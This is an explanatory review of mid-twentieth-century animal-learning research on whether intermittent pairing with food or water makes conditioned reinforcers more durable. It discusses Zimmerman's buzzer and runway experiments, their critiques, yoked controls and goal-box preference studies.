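# Intermittent pairing and the durability of conditioned reinforcers

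## What are conditioned reinforcers, and what does intermittent pairing mean?

A conditioned reinforcer is a stimulus, such as a sound or a light, that rewards behaviour because it has been paired with something rewarding in itself, such as food or water. Psychologists have studied these stimuli since the 1930s, mainly in rats, and in the 1950s they began asking how long the stimuli remain rewarding. A response that is rewarded only now and then usually persists longer after the rewards stop than one that is rewarded every time. By analogy, a buzzer that is followed by water only now and then might keep working as a reward for longer than one that is always followed by water.

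*Discrimination learning by preschool-aged children based on secondary reinforcement* (Fort, 1962) defined a primary reinforcer as something that a particular subject, in a particular situation, will learn to work for without earlier training. Water is a primary reinforcer for a thirsty rat, but hardly for one that has just drunk its fill. A conditioned reinforcer has little or no reward value at first and gains value through pairing with a primary reinforcer. Older papers, including Fort's, call this a "secondary reinforcer."

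An experimenter puts a thirsty rat in a box with a small dish, sounds a buzzer, and a moment later delivers a drop of water to the dish. The experimenter repeats this pairing until the rat goes to the dish whenever it hears the buzzer, then shuts off the water and adds a lever that only sounds the buzzer. If the rat presses the lever more than it would for a sound that was never paired with water, the buzzer has become a conditioned reinforcer. The comparison is necessary because rats press levers a little anyway and may find a new noise interesting.

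*Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes an early demonstration by B. F. Skinner, in which a click that had accompanied food reinforced lever pressing when no food came. Fort summarises work by Cowles (1937), who taught hungry chimpanzees to exchange tokens for food and then used the tokens to reward correct choices in new tasks. Tokens that the chimpanzees had never exchanged for food did not work. By 1962 the literature was large enough that Kelleher and Gollub's *A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement* (1962) ran to 55 pages.

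Extinction is both the phase in which the primary reinforcer no longer comes and the decline of behaviour during that phase. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* describes the usual course: behaviour drops steeply at first, then more slowly, until it returns to its level before training. The time this takes is the behaviour's resistance to extinction. After a rest the response partly returns, and relearning is faster than the original learning, so the decline is not simply forgetting. In the lever test of a conditioned reinforcer, pressing still produces the buzzer, but the water that gave the buzzer its value no longer comes.

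### The partial reinforcement extinction effect

*The Effect of Contingency on Expectation of Reward in Selective Learning* (Gore, 1966) describes a guessing experiment that the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys published in 1939. Before each trial, 78 people marked on a sheet whether they expected a light on the left to be followed by a second light on the right. In one series, the second light followed on all of the first 24 trials and none of the next 12. In a later series, it followed on a random half of the first 24 trials and none of the next 12. By the end of the 24 trials in which the second light always followed, people expected it 98% of the time, whereas their expectations never rose above chance when it followed only half the time. Yet once the second light stopped appearing, expectation took nine trials to fall to 10% in the series where it had followed half the time, compared with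 three in the series where it had always followed.

Everyone had the unbroken series first, which is a flaw in the design, although practice at noticing that the light had stopped should, if anything, have made the second decline faster. Detambel (1950) objected that once the light stopped for good, "no" was the right guess on every trial, so the game rewarded people for saying it. He gave people two keys and a light that neither key could turn on during extinction. Presses on the old key then fell only to the chance level, but somewhat faster after 100% reward than after 50%.

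Jenkins and Stanley (1950), whose formulation Gore quotes, reviewed the work of that decade and drew the general rule that, other things equal, behaviour lasts longer in extinction after partial reinforcement than after continuous reinforcement, provided that one counts single responses. The proviso is needed because the comparison can depend on what counts as a response. A rat that earned water for every fifth press may have learned five presses as one act, in which case 100 presses in extinction amount to 20 acts.

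The rule is now called the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and it has held up well. *Avian Emotions* describes it as ubiquitous, found in many species and under a wide range of conditions. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* restates it for teachers and therapists: behaviour that is rewarded every time appears quickly but also collapses quickly when reward ends.

It surprised people because the leading theory of the time, Clark Hull's, predicted the opposite. Hull held that each rewarded response strengthened a habit, and that a stronger habit should take longer to extinguish. Yet a rat rewarded for 20 of 100 responses usually keeps responding longer in extinction than a rat rewarded for all 100. *Resistance to Extinction* adds two findings that are equally hard to explain with Hull's theory, which are that under continuous reinforcement, larger rewards and longer training both tend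 to make extinction faster. Persistence is evidently a poor measure of how much a habit has been rewarded, and there are several competing theories of why.

Hilton (1967) observed that the effect was easy to reproduce, but that most of the evidence came from instrumental experiments with animals, in which the animal has to do something to get the reward. A reliable effect was extremely difficult to produce in the few animal studies that used classical conditioning, where the stimulus precedes food whatever the animal does. Sounding a buzzer before water is classical conditioning, so the durability of a seldom-rewarded response is weak evidence about the durability of a stimulus seldom paired with reward, which has to be tested separately.

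### What can be intermittent

The word "intermittent" causes much confusion in this literature because it can describe three features of an experiment. The first is the pairing of the buzzer with water. In continuous pairing, water follows every buzz, and in intermittent pairing it follows only some. The second is the reward for the response. If the rat has to nudge a panel to start each training trial, water may follow every nudge or only some. The third is the test, in which water is no longer given and the lever may sound the buzzer at every press or only at some.

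An experimenter can set each of these independently. Zimmerman's experiments, the most famous in the field, combined intermittent pairing in training with intermittent delivery of the buzzer in the test, so either could have caused the long runs of pressing. Fort reports that Fox and King (1961) separated the two. They trained one group with food after every buzz and another with food after 10% of buzzes. They then split each group into three, for which the buzzer followed none, 10% or all of the presses in the test.

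Pairing and response reward are harder to distinguish because both happen during training. The table shows ten trials in which the rat nudges the panel every time and gets water on two of the trials. Nondifferential and differential training differ only in when the buzzer sounds.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
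| Buzzer, nondifferential training | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Buzzer, differential training | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

In both differential and nondifferential training, the rat's nudge produces water on 20% of trials. Over ten trials of nondifferential training, the rat hears ten buzzes and gets water after two of them, so the pairing is intermittent. Over ten trials of differential training, it hears only two buzzes and gets water after both, so the pairing is continuous. If the buzzer remained reinforcing for a long time after differential training, that would therefore not be evidence that intermittent pairing makes conditioned reinforcers durable.

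Fort used the same contrast with kindergarten children, who pressed a button for chocolate sweets. At the 20% reward rate, a child made 75 presses and received 15 sweets. A coloured light followed all 75 presses in nondifferential training, but only the 15 rewarded presses in differential training. After unrewarded presses, some children in differential training saw a light of another colour and others saw no light.

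Fort gave every group the same number of pairings. The continuous group made 15 presses and got 15 lights and 15 sweets, while the children with 20% nondifferential training pressed five times as often and saw the light five times as often. If she had equalised the presses instead, the number of pairings would have differed. A difference between such groups may therefore come from the intermittency or from the extra practice and exposure.

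### Three ways to test a stimulus

The oldest test measures whether the stimulus keeps an old response going. Rats learn to press a lever for a buzz and water together, and then the water stops. Some rats still hear the buzz after each press, and others hear nothing. The extra pressing by the rats that hear the buzz measures its power as a reinforcer. *Function matters*, a review of research on clicker training, lists this comparison as one of two general methods. However, pressing during the test also depends on how often it earned water during training. If one group earned water for 20% of its presses and another for 100%, the partial reinforcement extinction effect alone would make the 20% group press for longer, with or without the buzz. The buzz also makes the test more like training, and that similarity may be enough to keep a rat pressing.

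Teaching a new response avoids most of this. As in the example above, the lever enters the box only after the water has gone, so pressing it has never earned water. The glossary in *The amygdala* describes the usual control, a second lever that does nothing. *Preconditioned cues have no value* used a stricter control, in which each of two levers produced a two-second cue. Rats pressed more for the cue that had come with reward than for the other, which a general liking for changes in sights or sounds cannot explain. The response must be new, however, and *Function matters* faults the one study that tried to train a new behaviour with a clicker because its flap press was physically the same act as the lever press the animals already knew. Fort pointed out that theorists cared most about new responses, while experimenters had mostly measured old ones.

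In the choice test, the animal picks between two outcomes. D'Amato, Lachman and Kivy (1958) first let hungry rats run to a goal box with food in it, then gave them 30 trials in a T-shaped maze with that box, now empty, at the end of one arm and an unfamiliar box at the end of the other. The number of visits to the old box measures preference, but not how hard a rat would work for the box, since the rat has to enter one arm or the other. It also depends on the alternative, because a rat is less drawn to a box it knows to be empty than to one it has never seen.

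All of these tests have to leave out the food or water. If the rat still got water, nobody could tell whether it was pressing for the buzz or for the drink. But each buzz without water also teaches the rat that the buzzer no longer signals water, so the test weakens the effect it measures. *Resistance to Extinction* recounts an experiment in which Seward and Levy placed rats directly in a goal box that no longer held food. Those rats later stopped running to the box sooner than rats without that experience, so merely being in the empty box had begun the extinction.

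In Fort's group of children with 20% nondifferential training, presses for the light that had come with sweets fell from an average of about 29 in the first two minutes of a ten-minute test to about 18 in the last two. Boredom may account for part of this decline, which is one reason a test needs a comparison button or lever as well as a record of responses over time.

How quickly a conditioned reinforcer loses its effect also depends on how often it is presented. If every lever press sounds the buzzer, the rat hears it 100 times without water in 100 presses, but if only one press in ten sounds it, the rat hears it about ten times. The buzzer can therefore seem to stay effective through a much longer period of pressing simply because the rat has heard it less.

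### Strength and durability

A conditioned reinforcer's strength is how much behaviour it supports at a given moment, and its durability is how slowly that support declines in extinction. In an invented example, one group of rats presses a lever for a buzzer and another presses for a tone, and neither group gets water. The buzzer supports 40 presses in the first ten minutes, and the tone supports 24. On average across each group, the buzzer then loses half its support in each further ten-minute block, while the tone loses a quarter.

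| Ten-minute block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzer | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 79 |
| Tone | 24 | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 79 |

The buzzer was a much stronger reinforcer at the start and the tone was much more durable, but after an hour both had produced the same total number of presses. A researcher who reported only the totals would conclude that the two stimuli were equally good reinforcers. If the test had ended after 20 minutes, the buzzer would have produced more presses (60 to 42), and if it had run for two hours, the tone would have produced more (93 to 80).

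If S is the number of presses in the first block and each later block has a fraction r of the presses in the block before it, then block n has S × r^(n−1) presses, and the total over N blocks is S × (1 − r^N) / (1 − r). The total depends on both S and r, so neither can be calculated from the total alone. Finding them requires the whole curve, or at least one count from an early block and one from a late block.

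Durability also has to be measured by the proportion of responding lost in each block. A lamp that started at 80 presses and lost half in every block would produce more presses than the buzzer throughout, but it would be exactly as durable because both lose the same proportion.

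## How did Zimmerman make a stimulus reinforce for so long, and did later controls bear him out?

Theorists in the 1950s wanted conditioned reinforcers to explain how animals and people learn new behaviour when no food or water follows it. Fort cites John Dollard and Neal Miller (1950) as an example. But the conditioned reinforcers that experimenters had made in the laboratory lost their effect within an afternoon, so they could not explain much about behaviour that lasts for months. Once the food or water stopped, a rat would press a few times for its click or buzz and then give up.

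In a 1957 article, *Durable Secondary Reinforcement*, the psychologist Donald W. Zimmerman described a method of training and testing a stimulus that was meant to make its reinforcing effect last, and a theory of why it would.

### The buzzer experiment of 1957

According to Fort, Zimmerman first trained thirsty rats to respond to a buzzer to get water. He then made the water gradually scarcer, until it followed only 10% of the buzzes. He put a bar in the box only after this training. Pressing the bar sounded the buzzer on a fixed-interval schedule, and the rats got no more water.

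On a fixed-interval schedule, the first press after a set time sounds the buzzer and restarts the clock, and earlier presses do nothing. If the interval were one minute, a rat could hear at most 60 buzzes an hour, no matter how often it pressed.

Fort calls the pressing "frequent and persistent" and takes it as a sign that the buzzer had become a strong conditioned reinforcer. She gives no totals, so we can't tell from her account how much longer Zimmerman's buzzer kept reinforcing than earlier ones did.

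The bar was new to the rats, so they could not have been pressing it out of an old habit. The buzzer, the bar itself or the rats' state must have kept them pressing.

### Intermittent twice over

Zimmerman theorized that a strong conditioned reinforcer needs intermittency in both training and testing. Water should follow the buzzer less and less often during training, and only some presses should sound the buzzer during the test.

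The argument for intermittent training resembles the usual reasoning about partial reinforcement. After continuous pairing, the first buzz without water is already new to the rat. But if water follows a random 10% of buzzes, the chance that the next ten buzzes all come without water is about 35%, and for the next twenty it is about 12%. The rat therefore needs to hear many buzzes in a row without water before the test differs noticeably from training. The proportion of buzzes followed by water has to be reduced gradually, because a rat that started at 10% might never learn that the buzzer was related to water.

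Intermittent delivery in the test works differently, by increasing the number of presses the rat makes for each buzz. Suppose, for illustration, that a rat gives up after hearing 20 buzzes without water if its training was continuous, and after 60 if its training was intermittent. The table shows how many times it would press before giving up.

| Training | Every press sounds the buzzer | One press in 15 sounds the buzzer |
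|---|---|---|
| Continuous pairing (gives up after 20 buzzes) | 20 presses | 300 presses |
| Intermittent pairing (gives up after 60 buzzes) | 60 presses | 900 presses |

In the rise from 20 presses to 900, intermittent pairing accounts for a factor of three and the thinner test schedule for a factor of fifteen. Even if intermittent pairing had no effect, the rat would still press 300 times on that schedule. Zimmerman's rats had both kinds of intermittency, so a large total from them would be weak evidence for an effect of intermittent pairing.

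The arithmetic also assumes that the number of buzzes, not the number of presses, determines when a rat quits. If a rat instead gives up after a certain amount of fruitless pressing, a thin schedule would not get more presses from it. There is some evidence for this in Logan's *Basic Laws of Learning* (2000), which summarizes experiments in a line or two each. It lists a 1953 experiment by James Dinsmoor and colleagues, who found that a conditioned reinforcer worked equally well whether it came continuously or periodically. That result counts against the half of Zimmerman's theory that concerns the test.

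### The runway experiment of 1959

In Zimmerman's second experiment, rats learned to leave a starting box and run down an alley to a goal box, where they found food on a variable-ratio schedule. On this schedule, the number of runs needed for each reward varies unpredictably around an average.

Zimmerman then stopped the food and added a bar to the starting box. Only some presses sounded a buzzer and opened the way to the runway, and the goal box at the far end was now empty. The schedule became leaner as the test went on, but the rats kept pressing for a long time.

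Zimmerman thought the rats were working for stimuli that had accompanied food, namely the buzzer, the opening of the box and perhaps the goal box itself. He attributed the durability of these stimuli to intermittent food in training and intermittent reinforcement in the test, as his theory predicted.

During the test, the rats' running broke down, but they kept jumping out of the starting box. This is hard to reconcile with Zimmerman's account, because the rats should have kept running to the goal box if it was still rewarding. Zimmerman could answer that the goal box had lost its value and the buzzer had not. The rats repeatedly found no food in the goal box, so it might well have lost its value first. But the pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that the rats pressed the bar because they wanted to get out of the starting box.

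Zimmerman withheld food but kept letting the rats out. If getting out was rewarding in itself, pressing still produced a primary reinforcer, and the long run of presses was ordinary rewarded behaviour on an intermittent schedule rather than an effect of the conditioned reinforcer.

Independent evidence suggested that getting out could be rewarding. Roberts, Lebow and Yoder (1961), in *Secondary reinforcement based on stimulus-change primary reinforcement*, switched on a light when they removed a box from around their animals. The light became a conditioned reinforcer, although it was paired with the removal of the box rather than with food. Zimmerman's buzzer could likewise have gained value from the release that followed it, and it would have kept that value as long as the releases continued.

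### Rats that never had the training

E. L. Wike, J. R. Platt and their colleagues tested the parts of Zimmerman's setup in three papers. In the first, *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing* (1962), Wike and Platt varied three things at once. In training, some rats got food on every run and others on only some runs. In the test, a press let some rats out every time and others only part of the time. A successful press also gave some rats both the buzzer and access to the runway, while others got access alone.

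None of the three factors, alone or in combination, significantly affected how much the rats pressed. Zimmerman's theory predicts that rats with partial food in training and partial payoff in the test should press more than the rest, and this experiment had every combination needed to show it. The buzzer result counts just as much against the theory, because removing the buzzer should have reduced pressing if it was the conditioned reinforcer.

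A non-significant difference doesn't prove there was no difference, though, and one of these results is a little suspicious because rats press more for most kinds of reward, conditioned or not, when the reward follows only some of the presses. An experiment that failed to detect this may not have been sensitive enough to detect a modest effect of the food training either.

In the second paper, *The reward value of getting out of a starting box*, Wike, Platt and Knowles (1962) tested whether the rats needed the food training at all. They used four groups of rats that had never had it. Two groups could leave the box after pressing, and they pressed as often as a group that had been through the full training. The experimenters confined the other two groups in the goal box after they pressed, and these groups pressed significantly less.

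The match between trained and untrained rats is the stronger of these results. For the untrained rats, the runway and goal box had never been paired with food, so they could not be conditioned reinforcers of the kind Zimmerman had in mind. The comparison with the confined rats is harder to interpret, because the groups could differ either because freedom rewarded pressing in the rats that could leave or because confinement punished it in the others.

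In *Drive and secondary reinforcement*, Wike, Platt and Scott (1963) again compared trained and untrained rats, but tested some while hungry (high drive) and others when fully fed. The hungry rats pressed significantly more than the fed ones, with or without the earlier training. Because untrained rats again did as well as trained rats, Wike and colleagues rejected Zimmerman's interpretation of his results.

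Zimmerman's account also predicts that hunger will increase pressing, since a hungry rat should work harder for a stimulus that has signaled food, so the effect of hunger alone would not have settled the matter. But his account cannot easily explain why hunger also increased pressing in rats for which nothing in the apparatus had ever signaled food.

Another possible explanation was that the rats pressed and left the box out of curiosity, because they liked to handle things and explore. Many psychologists assumed that strong hunger interferes with curiosity, which would mean that full rats should press more than hungry ones, but they pressed less. Wike and colleagues therefore found no support for the exploration account, though they also questioned that assumption. A hungry animal has good reason to look around, and so to leave a small, empty box. The experiments showed that getting out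 was enough to keep rats pressing, but not why rats like to get out.

Zimmerman's one remaining defence is that escape alone may be rewarding enough to keep a rat pressing throughout the test. A trained rat might then have little room to press more than an untrained one, which would hide any real contribution from conditioned reinforcement. Even if this is true, the long runs of pressing in 1959 are no longer a reason to believe that intermittent pairing makes a stimulus durable, because rats with no food training performed as well as rats with it.

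### Does the criticism reach the buzzer experiment?

The objection about escape does not apply to Zimmerman's 1957 experiment, in which pressing the bar only sounded the buzzer and did not let the rat leave. Wike and his colleagues ran their controls in the runway apparatus, so their results cannot explain why a rat would press a bar for a noise.

Another objection to the buzzer experiment is that a stimulus can make an animal respond more without rewarding the response, an effect psychologists called response facilitation. For example, Reid found in 1957, and others later confirmed, that food given during extinction prompted animals to start responding again, even though no response had produced it.

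A buzzer might do something similar in two ways. It might excite the rat, since a thirsty rat is likely to become more active when it hears a sound it associates with water, and an active rat in a small box will hit the bar more often. Or it might act as a cue to do whatever the rat did when it last heard the sound. The cue explanation is most plausible when the rat has heard the sound while pressing for food, as in the older extinction tests. In Zimmerman's experiment the buzzer had signalled water, so as a cue it should have drawn the rat towards the water and away from the bar, unless the two were close together.

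Cueing and reinforcing are difficult to pull apart because they tend to go together. Dinsmoor compared the two in 1950, and Logan summarises the result as a correlation between how well a stimulus worked as a cue and how well it reinforced responding in extinction. Other entries in his catalogue separate them to some degree:

- In an experiment by Ratner (1956), a click reinforced a new response although it had not been a clear signal for the animals to go and collect their food.
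- W. O. Jenkins (1950) varied the delay between a buzz and food during training. The longer the delay had been, the less the animals later pressed for the buzz. A general liking for noise cannot explain this, but excitement can, since a buzz that comes long before food may excite an animal less.
- In a 1965 experiment, a light that had accompanied food made animals more active but did not reinforce their responses. This is excitement without reward, and it shows that the alternative is a live one.

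Pairing a buzzer with food does not automatically make the buzzer exciting, either. *The functional properties of a conditioned cue*, a thesis from the University of Victoria, tested Marx and Murphy's suggestion that a buzzer paired with food motivates behaviour. One group of animals received the buzzer paired with food, and another group never did. Both groups then learned to run down a runway without the buzzer. During extinction, the buzzer sounded on every fifth trial, and the two groups did not differ. The thesis concluded that a buzzer becomes an effective motivator only if the animal has learned to act on it as a signal. Zimmerman's rats had learned to do this, so his buzzer may still have excited them.

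### The yoked control

The standard way to separate reward from excitement is to test rats in pairs. Both rats have had the same training with the buzzer, and each has a bar. When the first rat presses, the buzzer sounds in both boxes, but the second rat's presses do nothing. The second rat is "yoked" to the first, so it hears the same buzzes at the same moments. If the buzzer only excites rats, both should press about equally. If it rewards pressing, the first rat should press more, because only its presses produce the buzzer.

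In 1958, Wyckoff, Sidowski and Chambliss compared rats that sounded a buzzer by pressing with rats that heard it without having pressed, and found no reliable difference. Their result suggested that much of what psychologists had called conditioned reinforcement might be facilitation.

W. F. Crowder and colleagues replied in 1959 with four short papers titled *Secondary Reinforcement or Response Facilitation?*, each using a different test. In the first, they measured how long a response already learned for food lasted in extinction. In the second, they used a new response. In the third, they extinguished a response and then tried to restore it, and in the fourth, they measured how much of the response remained after a day without the stimulus. Logan reports that in all four, a stimulus that had accompanied food supported more behaviour when the animal's own responses produced it, which reinforcement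 predicts but facilitation alone does not.

The yoked design does not fully rule out facilitation. The first rat always hears the buzzer just after pressing, when it is standing at the bar, but the yoked rat may hear it while grooming in a corner. If the buzzer merely excites both rats for a few seconds, the first rat will press more because it is already at the bar, even if the buzzer is not rewarding. Four different tests gave the same result, which makes a purely excitatory account less likely, but they all share this weakness.

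Kelleher and Gollub's 1962 review found the alternatives "too limited" to cover the existing data, whereas conditioned reinforcement could tie together results from many methods. That judgement seems right for conditioned reinforcement as a whole, but it gives much less support to Zimmerman's particular claim. Crowder's experiments, as Logan describes them, test whether a stimulus that has accompanied food can reinforce behaviour at all, but they do not compare a stimulus that food always followed with one that it seldom followed.

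The 1957 experiment thus survives the criticism of the runway study, but it supports only modest conclusions. The buzzer probably did reinforce pressing, since other experimenters often found such effects with better controls. Fort mentions no yoked rats, so some of the pressing may have been due to excitement. Fort also mentions no rats with continuous pairing, and without them the experiment cannot show that making the water scarce made the buzzer's effect last.

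### Zimmerman's later experiments

A decade later, Zimmerman was still studying conditioned reinforcement in rats, but with a different approach. (Joseph Zimmerman, who published on conditioned reinforcement in the 1960s, was someone else.) In *Concurrent schedules of primary and conditioned reinforcement in rats* (Zimmerman, 1969), the animals earned water on a fixed-interval schedule, and a three-second stimulus came before each delivery. Zimmerman then made the same stimulus available for responses on a separate, concurrent schedule.

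Zimmerman (1970), in *Conditioned reinforcement of lever-pressing in rats by a brief stimulus*, used a chained schedule, in which responding in one stage leads to a second stage with its own stimulus, and responding there leads to the primary reinforcer. After some responses in the first stage, he briefly presented the second stage's stimulus without following it with the primary reinforcer. He chose conditions in which the rats responded slowly in the first stage, so that any reinforcing effect could be seen as an increase in rate, and the rate of pressing rose.

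When the two schedules run side by side, the stimulus continues to precede water on one while the experimenter measures what it can reinforce on the other. This avoids the old problem that testing a stimulus without water destroys the value being measured. An experimenter can keep a conditioned reinforcer working this way for as long as the water continues. But the continued pairing with water maintains the stimulus's value, so the method does not answer Zimmerman's original question about durability.

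## When the two kinds of pairing are compared in rats, which stimulus lasts longer?

Between 1949 and 1966, several psychologists tested whether intermittent pairing makes a stimulus more durable by training one group of animals with continuous pairing and another with intermittent pairing, then testing both groups in the same way. In most of these experiments, the animals trained with intermittent pairing showed a greater preference for the stimulus after the food had stopped. But few of the tests measured how quickly the preference faded, and some of the results that seem to favour intermittent pairing come from rats for which food always followed the stimulus.

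Fort reviewed the maze and lever experiments of 1949 to 1961 in a few sentences each. She reported which groups did better, but not how many rats each group had or how large the differences were.

### Goal boxes that were sometimes empty

D'Amato, Lachman and Kivy (1958) trained one group of rats with food in the goal box on every run and another with food on half of the runs. Both groups then had 30 unrewarded trials in a T-maze, where they chose between the old goal box and an unfamiliar one. Over the last 15 trials, the rats that had found food half the time chose the old box more often than the rats that had always found it.

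The difference appeared in the second half of the test, so it looks more like slower fading than a stronger initial attraction. Of the maze results in Fort's review, this one comes closest to a measurement of durability.

The timing also helps with a problem in choice tests. The rat decides how often it visits each box, so a rat with a stronger preference for the old box gets more extinction. For example, a rat that picks the old box on 12 of its first 15 trials finds it empty four more times than a rat that picks it on 8. Fort mentions no difference between the groups in the first 15 trials, so they had probably found the old box empty about equally often by the time they began to differ.

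Boyle (1961) got the same result in a U-shaped maze. Klein (1959) used six groups, which found food on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% or 100% of their runs. In 20 unrewarded T-maze trials, the groups with the lower percentages showed the strongest preference for the old box over a new one. A pattern across six groups is less likely to arise by chance than a difference between two, so Klein's experiment adds a good deal to the evidence from the other two experiments. The preference cannot keep growing as food becomes rarer, though, since a box that has never held food has no acquired value. Klein's lowest group still found food on one run in five, so his results don't show how much rarer food could become before the box lost its appeal.

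Saltzman (1949), the oldest of these experiments, is the exception. One group of rats found food in the goal box on every run, and another found food in the same box on only about 60% of runs. In a test of about 15 unrewarded trials in a U-maze, both groups chose that box more often than expected by chance, and Fort reports no advantage for the rats with intermittent pairing. Saltzman may have stopped testing too early to see a difference, since the rats of D'Amato and colleagues differed only after 15 trials. Finding food on 60% of runs is also only mildly intermittent compared with the lowest rates in Klein's experiment.

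### What else could make a rat prefer the old box?

As in Fort's experiment with children, an experimenter who gives food on only some runs can equalise the groups' runs or their meals, but not both. The number of pairings does seem to matter, at least when it varies a lot. Germeroth (1971), in *Secondary Reinforcement Strength in Relation to the Number of Reinforcements*, describes an experiment in which Hall gave 72 rats 25, 50 or 75 pairings of a goal box with food. The rats with 75 pairings made significantly more responses in extinction than the rats with 25. Bersh gave rats up to 120 pairings of a light with food, and found reliable differences only between 120 pairings and either 20 or none. Fort read the same two studies as showing little or no effect. If the experimenters equalised the runs, the rats fed on every run had more pairings. That should have helped them if it made any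 difference, but they still showed the weaker preference.

But North and Stimmel, whose work Germeroth also describes, found that rats given 90 or 135 rewarded training runs stopped running sooner in extinction than rats given 45. Equalising the runs can therefore mean comparing many rewarded runs with few, and the larger number may itself speed up extinction. To rule this out, an experiment would have to equalise runs for some groups and meals for others.

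The unfamiliar box is also attractive in itself. Fort cites Miles (1958), whose kittens preferred a chance to explore to a food dish that had always held food, and in her own experiment the children with continuous pairing tended to press for a new light. A rat used to finding food on every run has not met an empty goal box before, and may respond by looking elsewhere. A rat used to empty boxes has less reason to explore. The two rats could then choose differently even if the old box was equally rewarding to both.

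However, novelty wears off with each visit, so it should matter most in the early trials, but the rats of D'Amato and colleagues differed in the late ones. In those trials, the rats with 50% food also visited the new box less often, which should have kept it more novel for them and drawn them towards it. Novelty is therefore a poor explanation of that result. It could still explain Klein's result, because Fort does not report early and late trials separately for the 20 trials.

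Another possibility is harder to rule out: running to the box became persistent while the box itself gained no reinforcing power. The partial reinforcement extinction effect predicts that rats rewarded on half their runs will keep running for longer than rats rewarded on every run. A maze deals with part of this problem, because the rat has to run whichever arm it picks, so a general persistence in running favours neither box. But if the goal box was white and visible from the choice point, the rat may have learned in training to run towards white. That habit, if it persisted, would take the rat into the arm with the old box even if the box was no longer reinforcing.

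An experimenter could prevent this by hiding the boxes until the rat had entered an arm. The rat would then have to learn which way to turn, and only the old box at the end could reward the turn. Its choices should start near chance, shift towards the old box as it learns, and drift back towards chance as the box loses its value. A habit of approaching the old box when it is visible would produce a preference on the first trial. Fort does not describe what the rats could see from the choice point or how they chose at first, so the goal-box results could reflect either a durable reinforcer or a durable habit.

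### Stimuli that always came with food

A third group of Saltzman's rats also found food on about 60% of runs. On the other runs, these rats ended up in a visibly different box that held no food. With this procedure, called differential training, the food box always contained food. In the test, these rats preferred the food box significantly more than either of the other groups did.

According to Fort, Saltzman's experiment was the only one before hers to compare differential and nondifferential training directly. The comparison is valuable because both groups with 60% food were rewarded for running equally often but differed in how reliably the food box contained food. In the experiment by D'Amato and colleagues, the 50% rats differed from the 100% rats in both respects. When Saltzman held the reward for running constant, the box that always contained food was the better reinforcer, the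 opposite of what one would expect if intermittent pairing strengthened a reinforcer.

The alternative he offered may be part of the explanation. In the test, the other arm of the maze led to a box in which the rats had not found food. The rats with differential training had already learned that this box was empty, whereas the other rats had apparently never been in it. Some of the differentially trained rats' preference for the food box could therefore have been avoidance of the other box. Fort also argued, partly from her own results, that Saltzman had compared a strong form of differential training with a weak form of nondifferential training.

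McGuigan and Crockett (1958) found a similar advantage for differential training over continuous reward. Some of their rats ran to a box with food on some runs and to a different box without food on others. These rats later preferred the food box more strongly than rats that had found food on every run. The food box had always contained food for both groups, so the difference cannot have come from intermittent pairing. As in Saltzman's experiment, the differentially trained rats had learned that one box was empty.

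Armus and Garlich (1961) gave one group of rats food for 20% of their bar presses and another group food for every press. Just before each delivery of food, the rats heard the food dispenser and saw a flash of light. After an unrewarded press, nothing happened. In the test, the rats had two levers, one that produced the sound and light and one that did nothing. The rats rewarded for 20% of their presses chose the sound-and-light lever more often than those rewarded for every press.

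These rats earned food on 20% of their presses, which Fort describes as a "20% pairing" of the stimulus with food. But both groups got food every time they saw the flash, so the pairing was continuous in both, and the result is not evidence about intermittent pairing.

The advantage of the 20% rats must have come from something else. Fort does not say which lever was new. If the old lever produced the sound and light, the partial reinforcement extinction effect alone could have kept these rats pressing it. The flash may also have been more useful to them, because it distinguished the few presses that brought food from the many that did not. A rat that got food for every press could ignore it.

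The same factors may have affected the goal-box experiments. In nondifferential training, running is also rewarded only some of the time, and this, rather than the pairing, might account for some of the advantage over continuous reward.

In all three experiments with differential training, the differentially trained stimulus did better than the stimulus in ordinary continuous training, although both were continuously paired. Continuous pairing therefore seems to produce a weak reinforcer, if it does so at all, mainly when the response is also rewarded every time. This also counts against Fort's broader suspicion that continuous pairing makes conditioned reinforcers so weak that it had spoiled much earlier research. Experimenters had often found that varying the amount of food, the delay before it and the animals' hunger had little effect, and she thought this was because they had nearly always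 used continuous pairing.

### A buzzer and a tone instead of a box

Fox and King (1961) used a bar and a buzzer, which avoids the problems of running habits and unfamiliar boxes. They divided hungry rats into six groups, one for each combination of pairing in training (100% or 10%) and how often the buzzer followed a press in the test (never, 10% of the time or always). Fort reports that the reinforcing effect was strongest in the rats that had 10% pairing in training and heard the buzzer after 10% of presses in the test.

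This group did better than the rats that had 100% pairing and heard the buzzer after 10% of their presses. Both groups had the same schedule in the test, so the pairing probably caused the difference. The group also did better than the rats that had 10% pairing but heard the buzzer after every press, so the thin test schedule also had an effect.

Fort does not report whether 10% pairing still had an advantage when every press sounded the buzzer. If it did not, intermittent pairing may help only when the stimulus is also delivered intermittently, as Zimmerman had proposed. A year later, Wike and Platt found no effect of partial food training, but their rats could leave a box by pressing, which may have hidden a difference.

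The two groups whose presses never sounded the buzzer serve as controls for restlessness. If 10% pairing had simply made rats more restless, they would have pressed the bar more even without the buzzer. These controls do not rule out excitement from the buzzer itself, since a rat that presses more also hears more buzzes, and Fort mentions no yoked rats.

Knott and Clayton (1966), in *Durable secondary reinforcement using brain stimulation as the primary reinforcer*, replaced food with a weak electric current to the brain. James Olds and Peter Milner had discovered in 1954 that rats will press a lever repeatedly for such a current if the electrode is in certain areas. Brain stimulation has an advantage over food for this question because the rat does not have to go anywhere to collect it. The rat therefore cannot learn during training to keep approaching a dish or goal box, a habit that could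 carry over into the test.

The method built on an experiment by Stein, which Hallonquist (1970) describes in *The Establishment of Durable Resistance to Extinction*. Stein first measured how often rats pressed each of two levers, one of which sounded a tone. He then took the levers away and paired the tone with stimulation 400 times. When he put the levers back, the rats pressed the tone lever significantly more than before.

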